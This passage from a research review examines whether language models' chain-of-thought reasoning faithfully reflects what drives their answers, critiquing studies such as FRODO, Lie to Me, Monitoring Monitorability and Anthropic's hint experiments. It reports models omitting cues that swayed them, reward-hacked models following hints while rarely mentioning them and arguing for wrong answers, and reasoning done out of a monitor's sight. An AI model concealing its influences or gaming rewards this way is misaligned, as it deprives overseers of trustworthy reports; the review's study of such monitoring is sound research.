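GPT-4 was more capable than ChatGPT on all three tasks. Measured by the indirect effect, it depended much less than ChatGPT on the supplied reasoning on GSM8K but more on the other two tasks, so greater capability does not always reduce reliance.

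On GSM8K, Paul and colleagues found that GPT-4 corrected the altered steps instead of following them. If the accuracies in the table are the baselines, GPT-4 still answered about 60% of the problems correctly when given the wrong reasoning, while ChatGPT answered about 14% correctly. ChatGPT's tiny direct effect is consistent with this, because it kept following the supplied steps even after the question had changed. GPT-4's lower indirect effect therefore partly reflects error correction, and it doesn't show that GPT-4 had no use for written steps, since it wrote new ones. The corruption test has the same weakness, because a model that corrects an inserted error gets the same score as a model that ignores its text.

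The rise on StrategyQA may also partly reflect the models' different starting accuracies. Subtracting the indirect effect leaves both models at about 54% accuracy. The effect is a net change in accuracy, so a wrong answer that becomes right cancels a right answer that becomes wrong. ChatGPT started with more wrong answers, so more of its changes could have cancelled out.

ChatGPT's indirect effect on GSM8K fell from 65.6 points for problems with two reasoning steps to 21 for problems with six. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful, whereas Lanham and colleagues had found that models relied more on their reasoning for harder sums. Accuracy may also explain this conflict, because a model that already gets many long problems wrong has less accuracy to lose, so its indirect effect on them will be smaller.

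Paul and colleagues also gave reasoning written by GPT-4 to smaller models. The indirect effect on GSM8K was 27.5 points for Llama 2 7B and 57.2 for Llama 3 70B, which they take as evidence that size increases faithfulness. But these models also belong to different generations. The chat version of Llama 2 7B, which is the same size but which Meta also trained on human feedback, had an indirect effect of only 1.4 points. The 26.1-point difference that training made is nearly as large as the 29.7-point difference between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B.

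### Answers that are predictable before the reasoning begins

If a model's answer is already determined before it writes any reasoning, its internal activations at that point might reveal the answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible, all had two possible answers. For each model and task, they took the activations at the last token before the reasoning and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space. They then scored each new question by how closely its activations matched that direction.

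They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On questions about anachronisms and about social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On sports it was between 0.808 and 0.961. It was lowest on logical deduction, the task where reasoning helped most:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
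|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 64.2% | 67.6% | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 72.4% | 83.2% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.4% | 88.6% | 0.778 |

In both families, the largest model's answers were the easiest to predict before it wrote anything, but the largest models also gained more from reasoning than the smallest. Gemma 2 9B gained 24.2 points, although its final answers were fairly predictable in advance. So a model sometimes needs reasoning to give even a predictable answer. Its activations may already partly indicate the right answer before it can give that answer reliably.

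Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with dots, using questions the models had originally answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on sports, where 52% changed. That figure probably overstates how much the model relied on its reasoning, because it scored 77.8% on sports when asked to answer directly. Its accuracy with and without reasoning suggests that no more than about a quarter of its correct answers depended on the reasoning, so the dots themselves probably disrupted its answers.

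Misleading reasoning had a much larger effect than missing reasoning. On the anachronism questions, reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer changed more than half of every model's answers, even though most of the models gained little or nothing from their own reasoning. Truncating the reasoning would not have revealed this effect on its own. A method that tries to increase reliance on stated reasoning can therefore train a model to follow its reasoning even on questions where the reasoning adds nothing.

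Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction they had found affects the answer by pushing the models' activations along it while the models wrote. Answers often flipped, and more often than when the researchers pushed equally hard in an unrelated direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it wrote true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. But the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision.

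None of these five models had the extended reasoning training that newer systems receive. When Cox and colleagues tried the method on one model with that training, they could partly predict its answers but had little success in changing them. The experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B described earlier are a better guide to large reasoning models. In those experiments too, early prediction worked well on recall questions and less well on hard science questions.

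### Misreporting an influence is a separate problem

A model can rely on its stated reasoning and still leave out what influenced it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested for such omissions in 12 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young ran the biased-prompt test on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the cue suggested, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence.

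The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Many of the models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Young compared the rate with the number used per token and found that it explained little of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.07). For example, GPT-OSS-120B uses about 5 billion parameters per token and acknowledged the cue 84.9% of the time, while QwQ-32B uses 32 billion and acknowledged it 56.3% of the time.

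Young concludes that training method and model family predict acknowledgement better than size does. Some comparisons support this. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think scored 24.7 points higher than QwQ-32B, which has the same number of parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15.1 points higher than DeepSeek-R1, an older model that uses the same number of parameters per token. But the models in each pair also differ in data, age and design, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of training method. With only 12 models, the weak correlation with size could reflect anything from a moderate negative relationship to a fairly strong positive one.

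The judge matters as well. Young also scored the reasoning with a keyword search, backed by a panel of three other language models for unclear cases:

| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |

Young writes that the ranking of models stays stable under both methods, but Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first. The two OLMo models are the nearest thing to a comparison of size within one family. The larger one acknowledges cues more often when Claude is the judge, but the smaller one does when keywords and the panel are used. The gap between the two 32B models also shrinks from 24.7 points to 5.4.

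Acknowledgement also varied with the type of cue and between the reasoning and the final answer. Claude found acknowledgement in 79.4% of cases with an improperly obtained answer key, but in 35.5% of cases where the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the same answer before. By a rougher keyword count, GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases and never in its final answers.

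None of this measures how much the models needed their reasoning. The evidence that capable models need their reasoning less on easy questions therefore doesn't imply that their stated reasoning is a less accurate account of what influenced their answers.

### Replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer

The Llama 2 results suggested that following Lanham and colleagues' advice to choose a less capable model would greatly reduce accuracy. With newer models, users can often choose how long the model reasons, so a smaller model may be able to make up for its size by reasoning at greater length.

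In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, studied this trade at OpenAI. They measured monitorability, which is how well a second model can predict a specific property of a model's behaviour from its output, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. This is a different goal from faithfulness. Reasoning can be an incomplete account of the model's process and still reveal the cheating. Their score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

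$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip.

Guan and colleagues list lower reliance on stated reasoning in larger models as one reason monitorability might decline. OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), explains that a larger model performs more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its thinking internally.

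To test this, the researchers trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. They then trained each model further on the same math, science and coding tasks and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. They compared models at equal capability, measured by the average score on graduate-level science, competition math and programming problems.

The researchers found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could often match a larger one reasoning briefly, and that it was easier to monitor. However, this takes more computation when the model runs. If the larger model used that extra computation to reason for longer, it would be slightly more capable but harder to monitor. The researchers call the small loss of capability from choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". It is an accuracy cost in this report's sense, with the larger model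 at the same computing budget as the baseline.

The smaller model may be easier to monitor because it writes more in these comparisons, rather than because of its size. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. They trained each model only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend. OpenAI adds that the capability tests resembled the training tasks, and that the trade-off might differ on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also leaves out the longer wait, which could be a problem for some users.

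The trade also depends on having problems that the larger model can't solve without written reasoning. In September 2026, TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* reported that OpenAI's Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text than earlier models. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that it appeared to solve hard competition math problems "entirely in its head". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that confused reporting could start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. This is an observation about one model, without a controlled comparison of sizes. But if Greenblatt is right, competition math, one of the measures of capability in OpenAI's experiment, is becoming a test on which written reasoning adds little, as ARC Easy was for the 175B model in 2023.

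## 2024: Training objectives that tie the answer to the reasoning

Separate calls, solvers and factored decomposition all limit what a model can see when it answers. In 2024, two groups tried to make a model depend on its stated reasoning while still letting it see the question. Paul and colleagues trained small models with the FRODO method and reported that both accuracy and reliance on the stated reasoning improved. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues tried three simpler methods on larger models and concluded that none reliably made reasoning more faithful (*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*).

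### FRODO's writer and answerer

FRODO splits the work between two small models. The inference module (the writer) reads the question and writes the reasoning. The reasoning module (the answerer) reads the question and the reasoning, then gives the answer.

The writer first learns to imitate correct reasoning produced by GPT-3. It then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts, one better than the other. The better text, $r_w$, is the correct reasoning. The worse text, $r_l$, is either counterfactual, meaning that it leads to a different answer, or irrelevant. For a question $x$, let $\pi_\theta(r \mid x)$ be the probability that the writer produces reasoning $r$, and $\pi_{\text{sft}}(r \mid x)$ the same probability before DPO began. The loss is

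$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(f(x, r_w) - f(x, r_l)\big), \qquad f(x, r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{sft}}(r \mid x)},$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and Paul and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25. At the start both values of $f$ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correct reasoning and halves that of the counterfactual, the loss falls to 0.53. This makes the writer's reasoning more often correct, but it does nothing to make the answer depend on it.

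That is the job of the answerer's three losses. Write $y_w$ for the correct answer and $y_l$ for the wrong answer that the counterfactual reasoning supports:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PREF}} = \max(0,\; m - \text{IE}), \qquad \text{IE} = \log P(y_w \mid x, r_w) - \log P(y_w \mid x, r_l).$$

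The first loss rewards the correct answer after correct reasoning, and the second rewards the wrong answer after counterfactual reasoning. The third penalises the answerer unless swapping the reasoning lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by at least a margin $m$. The published formula uses $t \cdot \text{IE} + m$ instead of $m - \text{IE}$, which fits the stated aim only if the label $t$ is −1. The total loss is a weighted sum of the three.

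One of the paper's questions asks whether a wandering albatross could fly from Bucharest to New York without a rest. The correct reasoning is that an albatross can cover at least 15,000 km and the distance is 7,670 km, so the answer is "yes". The counterfactual reasoning supposes that the distance is more than 15,000 km, so the answer is "no". The table compares three invented answerers:

| Answerer | Chance of "yes" after correct reasoning | Chance of "no" after counterfactual reasoning | First two losses combined | IE |
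|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reasoning, confident of "yes" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0 |
| Ignores the reasoning, undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Follows the reasoning | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 2.94 |

An answerer that doesn't use the reasoning gives "yes" the same probability $p$ both times, so its combined loss is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$. This is at least 1.39, regardless of what the answerer has learned about birds. For both losses to be small, the answer has to depend on the reasoning.

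An answerer could still respond to the reasoning without following it, though. On a yes-or-no question, it could work out the answer from the question alone, then switch to the opposite answer if it detected a false distance in the reasoning. That would satisfy all three losses. The writer also gets the question, so its reasoning could still be biased, as with Selection-Inference and the solvers.

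The counterfactual loss comes from *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model on reasoning from a 20-billion-parameter one. The model was about as accurate as the same model trained without the loss, and its reasoning was a better guide to its answers. Each training example carried a keyword that marked it as factual or counterfactual. On yes-or-no tasks, this allows an even easier shortcut, since the model can learn to reverse its answer based on the keyword alone.

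### Where FRODO's accuracy comes from

Paul and colleagues used T5-large (770 million parameters) for both modules. They tested it on StrategyQA, OpenBookQA, QuaRel (two-option questions about relationships such as weight and speed) and QASC (eight-option science questions). The most important baseline, "fine-tuning with reasoning", also uses one model to write reasoning and another to answer. Both are trained on GPT-3's correct reasoning, but without DPO or the causal losses.

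| Method | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.6% | 74.6% | 65.0% | 58.6% | 64.0% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 63.6% | 77.7% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 66.6% |
| MARIO | 65.1% | 79.9% | 66.1% | 60.1% | 67.8% |
| FRODO | 68.4% | 83.4% | 70.2% | 64.2% | 71.6% |
| FRODO without DPO | 66.2% | 82.2% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 69.7% |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 65.2% | 82.1% | 66.4% | 60.1% | 68.5% |
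| FRODO without the margin loss | 65.5% | 81.3% | 66.2% | 62.1% | 68.8% |

Paul and colleagues claim in their introduction that FRODO gains 2 to 3 points over fine-tuned baselines, but in their results they report a gain of 4.1 points over fine-tuning with reasoning. The gain calculated from their table is 5.0 points, and it is at least 4.7 on every dataset. Whichever figure is right, FRODO was more accurate than fine-tuning with reasoning.

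GPT-3's correct reasoning can't explain FRODO's lead over fine-tuning with reasoning, because both methods used it. Adding that reasoning to plain fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2.6 points, with most of the gain on StrategyQA. FRODO without DPO is the best test of the causal losses, because the model that generates its reasoning is fine-tuned in the ordinary way. This version beat fine-tuning with reasoning by about three points, and DPO added about two more. On OpenBookQA, removing either causal loss reduced FRODO's 4.7-point gain to less than one point.

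But training with the causal losses also adds text the baseline never saw, written by a stronger model. This counterfactual reasoning describes what would have to be true for a wrong answer to be right, which teaches the answerer about the subject. Paul and colleagues didn't train a baseline on this text without the causal losses, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra text. MARIO, the method from *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023), gained 1.3 points over the same baseline by rewarding reasoning for qualities such as plausibility and consistency. Better reasoning can therefore raise accuracy somewhat without any causal loss.

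FRODO also improved accuracy on datasets it wasn't trained on. A 3-billion-parameter version trained on OpenBookQA scored 69.4% on StrategyQA, compared with 67.6% for the baseline. After training on QASC, the scores were 56.2% and 53.2%, not far above guessing on a yes-or-no task. Paul and colleagues give the average gain as 2.6 points, though these two gains average 2.4. On GSM8K, the method raised Llama 2 7B from 17.8% to 21.1% and Mistral from 40.4% to 44.6%, so the gains aren't limited to T5.

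### What FRODO did to reliance

Paul and colleagues measured robustness by the indirect effect (the accuracy a model loses when it receives different reasoning), using reasoning written by GPT-4.

| Method (3 billion parameters) | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
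| FRODO without the margin loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |

The gains over fine-tuning with reasoning are 7.7 and 2.0 points, and their average is close to the 4.5 that Paul and colleagues report overall. The counterfactual loss contributed most, as expected, because it trains almost exactly what the test measures. "Robustness" is an odd word for this, since a high score means that wrong reasoning easily misleads the model. FRODO also has higher accuracy to begin with, so its accuracy can fall further on this test.

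The comparison doesn't include the direct effect, so it can't show whether FRODO weakened the shortcut from question to answer. One of the paper's examples suggests that the shortcut remained. In it, a kitten knows that carpet is rougher than skin, and the question is whether scratching carpet generates more or less heat than scratching skin. The writer produced only the statement that a cat generates heat when it scratches a surface. FRODO correctly answered "more heat", but that statement doesn't compare rough surfaces with smooth ones, so the answerer must have got the comparison from the question or guessed.

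For the quality of the explanations, Paul and colleagues used a measure called LAS. A separate model, the simulator, tries to predict the answer $a'$ that the tested model gave, first from the question $q$ alone and then with the reasoning $r$ as well:

$$\text{LAS} = \text{Acc}(q, r \to a') - \text{Acc}(q \to a').$$

If the simulator predicts 60% of answers from the question alone and 85% when it also sees the reasoning, the LAS score is 25 points. FRODO scored much higher on StrategyQA than ordinary chain of thought, fine-tuning with reasoning, and SCOTT. This shows that FRODO's reasoning and answers agree, which is useful, but post-hoc reasoning can also agree perfectly with an answer. LAS stands for "leakage-adjusted simulatability", but the formula given here doesn't adjust for reasoning that gives the answer away.

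Reasoning can also be false even when the answer agrees with it. For a question about whether the Illuminati card game is still popular, FRODO's writer generated the claim that the game was discontinued in the 1990s, and the answerer gave the correct answer, no. But the reference reasoning mentions a new edition in 2007.

### Examples, fine-tuning and activation editing

Ley and colleagues modified the truncation test. At each cut, they recorded the probability that the model gave to its final answer, instead of checking whether the early answer matched it. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B on AQuA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA.

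They tried to teach the model to write more like its most faithful chains of thought. The model answered each training question either once or ten times, and when it answered ten times, they kept the chain with the highest truncation score. They then selected chains either at random or by highest score, with or without those that led to wrong answers. They used the eight resulting selections as worked examples in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They couldn't test a fine-tuned GPT-4 because OpenAI's service had errors at the time.

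Each cell below shows accuracy and then the truncation score, before and after. "Before" is an ordinary chain of thought with no examples or training. "After" is the one of the eight selections with the highest truncation score, or the most accurate of those that tied.

| Method and model | AQuA | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, GPT-4 | 64 → 68%; 0.49 → 0.52 | 56 → 60%; 0.21 → 0.28 | 90 → 82%; 0.04 → 0.11 |
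| Examples, GPT-3.5 | 60 → 59%; 0.64 → 0.67 | 47 → 54%; 0.40 → 0.47 | 64 → 73%; 0.30 → 0.34 |
| Examples, Llama 3 8B | 43 → 44%; 0.61 → 0.65 | 38 → 47%; 0.41 → 0.43 | 56 → 60%; 0.23 → 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 | 60 → 61%; 0.64 → 0.66 | 47 → 45%; 0.40 → 0.51 | 64 → 61%; 0.30 → 0.36 |
| Fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B | 43 → 50%; 0.61 → 0.67 | 38 → 42%; 0.41 → 0.48 | 56 → 55%; 0.23 → 0.31 |

Picking the best of eight makes the truncation scores look better than they are, but most of the gains are still small. No single selection was best across models and tasks, which supports the conclusion that these methods don't generalise.

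The evidence that accuracy falls is weaker. Ley and colleagues write that examples improve faithfulness but often lower accuracy, but accuracy rose in ten of the 15 cells, or in eight if ties go to the less accurate selection. Most of these accuracies have a standard error of about 5 points, and no change in the table reaches two standard errors. The clearest loss is GPT-4's on TruthfulQA, where the model was already 90% accurate and hardly needed its reasoning.

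They also report that fine-tuning Llama for faithfulness on TruthfulQA lowered accuracy by about 20%, but the size of that loss depends on the baseline. Llama scored 55% after training on its most faithful chains of thought, one point below its score with an ordinary chain of thought. The 20-point loss is relative to a version fine-tuned on questions and correct answers without any reasoning, which scored 75%. Training on correct answers evidently helps with common misconceptions in a way that training on the model's own chains of thought does not.

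That answers-only baseline also casts doubt on the measure. On LogiQA, it raised Llama's truncation score from 0.41 to 0.65, while the best training on faithful reasoning reached 0.48. There is no obvious reason why training without reasoning should make answers depend so much more on reasoning. The model may have become less confident overall. If it gives its final answer a probability of 0.35 at every cut, including after the full text, the area above the curve is 0.65 even though the reasoning has not changed that probability.

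**Activation editing** changes a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its weights. Ley and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of Llama's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to predict whether a chain of thought would score above the median for faithfulness. They then picked the two, four or eight most predictive heads and shifted their activations in the "faithful" direction at one of three strengths. None of the nine combinations improved both accuracy and faithfulness on both AQuA and TruthfulQA. The best settings for faithfulness were often not the best for accuracy, and they differed between datasets. A classifier can find activations that correlate with faithful reasoning but don't cause it.

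### Why the two papers disagree

The difference in training data matters more than the choice of model. In Ley and colleagues' fine-tuning data, a question's reasoning always leads to the answer beside it, and no example requires the model to give a different answer when the reasoning changes. A model can therefore fit those answers using only the question. FRODO's counterfactual pairs prevent this, so the failure of fine-tuning in Ley and colleagues' paper is not evidence against FRODO's objective.

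The tests also differ in what they measure. FRODO directly trains the model to follow the reasoning it receives, which the indirect effect measures, but only indirectly trains it to need that reasoning, which truncation measures.

Paul and colleagues' definition of faithfulness includes reaching a correct answer. This also makes them less likely to find a trade-off, because a writer that makes fewer mistakes improves both faithfulness and accuracy. Ley and colleagues' measure is more likely to show a trade-off, because a model that learns to answer correctly without its reasoning scores lower on faithfulness.

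The baselines also differ. Paul and colleagues compare their method with a fine-tuned baseline, which isolates most of what the method adds. Ley and colleagues' main baseline is chain of thought without fine-tuning, so their results mix the effect of selecting faithful examples with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning that isn't designed to improve faithfulness can lower accuracy. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) found that all three models it tested became less accurate on GSM8K with a chain of thought after such fine-tuning. The faithfulness of GPT-4's reasoning barely changed, but Llama 3 8B's declined after training on some datasets.

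Model size may explain part of the difference too. FRODO's main accuracy results come from a model with 770 million parameters, which has little stored knowledge and can gain a lot from a stronger model's reasoning. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) retested FRODO on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that it raised accuracy on some tasks and lowered it on others.

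## 2025 and 2026: Rewards for right answers and rewards for honest reasoning

Research on FRODO and earlier methods measured how changing the way a model reasons affected its accuracy. Since late 2024, AI developers have released reasoning models trained largely through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, and each update makes the attempts that reached the right answer more likely. The reverse question is whether this training, which raises accuracy, makes stated reasoning less faithful.

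Either result is plausible. Hard problems may make a model's answers depend more on its written steps. But the content of the steps doesn't affect the reward, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether it contradicts the reasoning or follows from it.

### Anthropic's experiment with Claude

In 2025, Anthropic ran the biased-prompt test on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek-R1. The prompts contained hints, including a professor's opinion and false metadata containing an answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time and in R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

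The researchers suspected that the questions were too easy to require written reasoning. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and coding problems, rewarding only correct results, and expected it to mention hints more often as it relied more on its reasoning. The rate at which it mentioned hints at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on the harder science questions of GPQA. If the larger gain was on MMLU and both gains are measured up to the plateau, the rates began at about 17% and 14% and rose by only 11 and 6 points. Training for right answers didn't reduce faithfulness on this test, but the model still didn't mention most hints.

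The results were worse when the reward was faulty. Anthropic also rewarded models for choosing a wrong answer whenever a hint pointed to it. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares this kind of training with a search for better prompts, which leaves the model unchanged. Prompts that led to frequent cheating often described the cheat in detail, while models that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently, and generally in passing.

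A comparison of released models is more favourable to reinforcement learning. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. They suggest that the non-reasoning model's low rate may come partly from reward models, which score responses during training. R1's rate was 20 points higher than in Anthropic's test, so the figure depends heavily on the choice of cues and on what researchers count as a mention.

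### Conflicting results in 2026

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, cite a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy holds steady. The finding comes from Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, who tested 12 open models on 7,186 problems in code, math, logic, law and other subjects. They placed a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. To count as faithful on a problem, a model had to meet three conditions:

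- Without the flawed argument, its reasoning and answer support the same option, or it explains why they differ.
- The same is true with the flawed argument in place.
- The flawed argument changes the conclusion of either its reasoning or its answer.

Suppose the inserted argument for the Huhulian problem gives 24% as the share of all Huhulians who own at least four televisions. A model passes if it accepts this and answers 24%. It fails if it continues as if the argument were sound but then answers 7.2%, because it has corrected the error silently. By the published formula, it also fails if it points out the error and returns to 7.2%, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. That seems wrong, since its reasoning explains why it rejected the argument. This flaw probably doesn't account for most of the failures, though, because inconsistency was a more common cause than lack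 of change.

To study the effect of training, Han and colleagues compared versions of two model families. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written solutions.

| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

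Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness by 13.7 points in one model family and 10.5 points in another. Each percentage is based on up to about 5,000 problems, so the drops are too large to be chance, though they come from only two families. Basu and Chakraborty's summary omits the MiMo model that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, whose faithfulness fell by less than a point. Han and colleagues write that faithfulness can fall even when accuracy is maintained. Across all their models and tasks, they found almost no correlation (0.09) between accuracy and faithfulness after adjusting for differences between models and between tasks.

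They argue that supervised fine-tuning rewards a coherent response from start to finish, while reinforcement learning rewards mainly the format and the final answer. This is plausible, because a model that recovers from its own mistakes will get more answers right whether or not it writes down the correction. Their direct evidence is weaker. When they scored responses from four DeepSeek-R1 models with an open-source reward for reasoning steps, inconsistent responses scored slightly higher on average (0.67 against 0.63), but consistent responses scored higher in the two larger models.

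Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report gains from the same general kind of training in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for 800 steps on different kinds of problems, rewarding only accuracy and format. Their main measure is the monitorability score that Guan and colleagues used at OpenAI. Most of their tests added a hint to the question. The table averages both models' results over science, code and general-knowledge tests.

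| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Despite the paper's title, the gains are not universal, and some come with losses elsewhere. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it harder to monitor on code and on a test for deliberate underperformance. The figures for early training use the best point in the first 300 steps, so random fluctuation alone would produce some gain. Instruction-following data gave the largest early improvement, but training on it alone substantially lowered the smaller model's performance on other tasks.

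Two further tests on the smaller model varied its training. Raising the output limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved its performance but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on hard math problems gave a monitorability score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones, and performance was also much lower after training on the hard problems. Anthropic had hoped that harder problems would raise monitorability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that their model solved the hard problems too rarely to learn much from them.

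The two papers differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | Han and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Released versions of two 7B models | Two models of 1.5B and 4B, which they trained themselves |
| Training | The developers' complete training | Up to 800 steps, with tests along the way |
| What they alter | The start of the model's reasoning | Mostly the question, by adding a hint |
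| What they measure | Whether reasoning and answer agree and respond to the change | Whether a monitor can detect the influence from the reasoning |
| Result | Losses of 10.5 and 13.7 points | Early gains of 0.06 to 0.17, then smaller gains or losses |

The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because Xiong and colleagues' models had already had supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning, and so had the two models that lost faithfulness in Han and colleagues' test. The amount of training may matter more, since the early gains soon slowed and the math gains partly reversed.

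The choice of measure probably matters too, because a model can become better at mentioning hints while silently correcting more errors. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability rose as the models' attention to the question increased, and tended to fall as attention from the answer to the reasoning increased. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, though. When they changed the conclusion of the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's answers usually followed the changed conclusion more closely at the points in training where the model was easier to monitor.

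Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their own sample. They deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. On grade-school math, the answer changed 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and over 90% for two DeepSeek-R1 models, but only 9% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

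That conclusion is doubtful for two reasons. The researchers classified Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training because of how it behaved on their test, which makes the argument partly circular. The o4-mini figures are also odd. When o4-mini was given a single sentence of its reasoning about whether a film review was positive or negative, it repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing would match about half the time, so o4-mini probably often failed to give a usable answer. If so, the deletion test would count those failures as reliance on the missing sentence.

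*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes, more cautiously, that rewarding only correct answers can raise accuracy without making the answer depend more on the reasoning or making the reasoning sufficient to reach the answer. This conclusion fits the evidence better than a general claim that such training helps or harms faithfulness.

### Verbalisation fine-tuning

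If correct answers don't reliably bring faithful reasoning, developers can train for it directly. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to state when a cue had influenced its answer. They call the method verbalisation fine-tuning, and it has three steps:

1. Ask the model a question with and without a cue that points to a wrong answer.
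2. If the cue changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't say so, have Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning from the version without the cue. The edited text acknowledges the cue and ends in the wrong answer.
3. Fine-tune the model on these edited examples, along with examples in which the cue made no difference.

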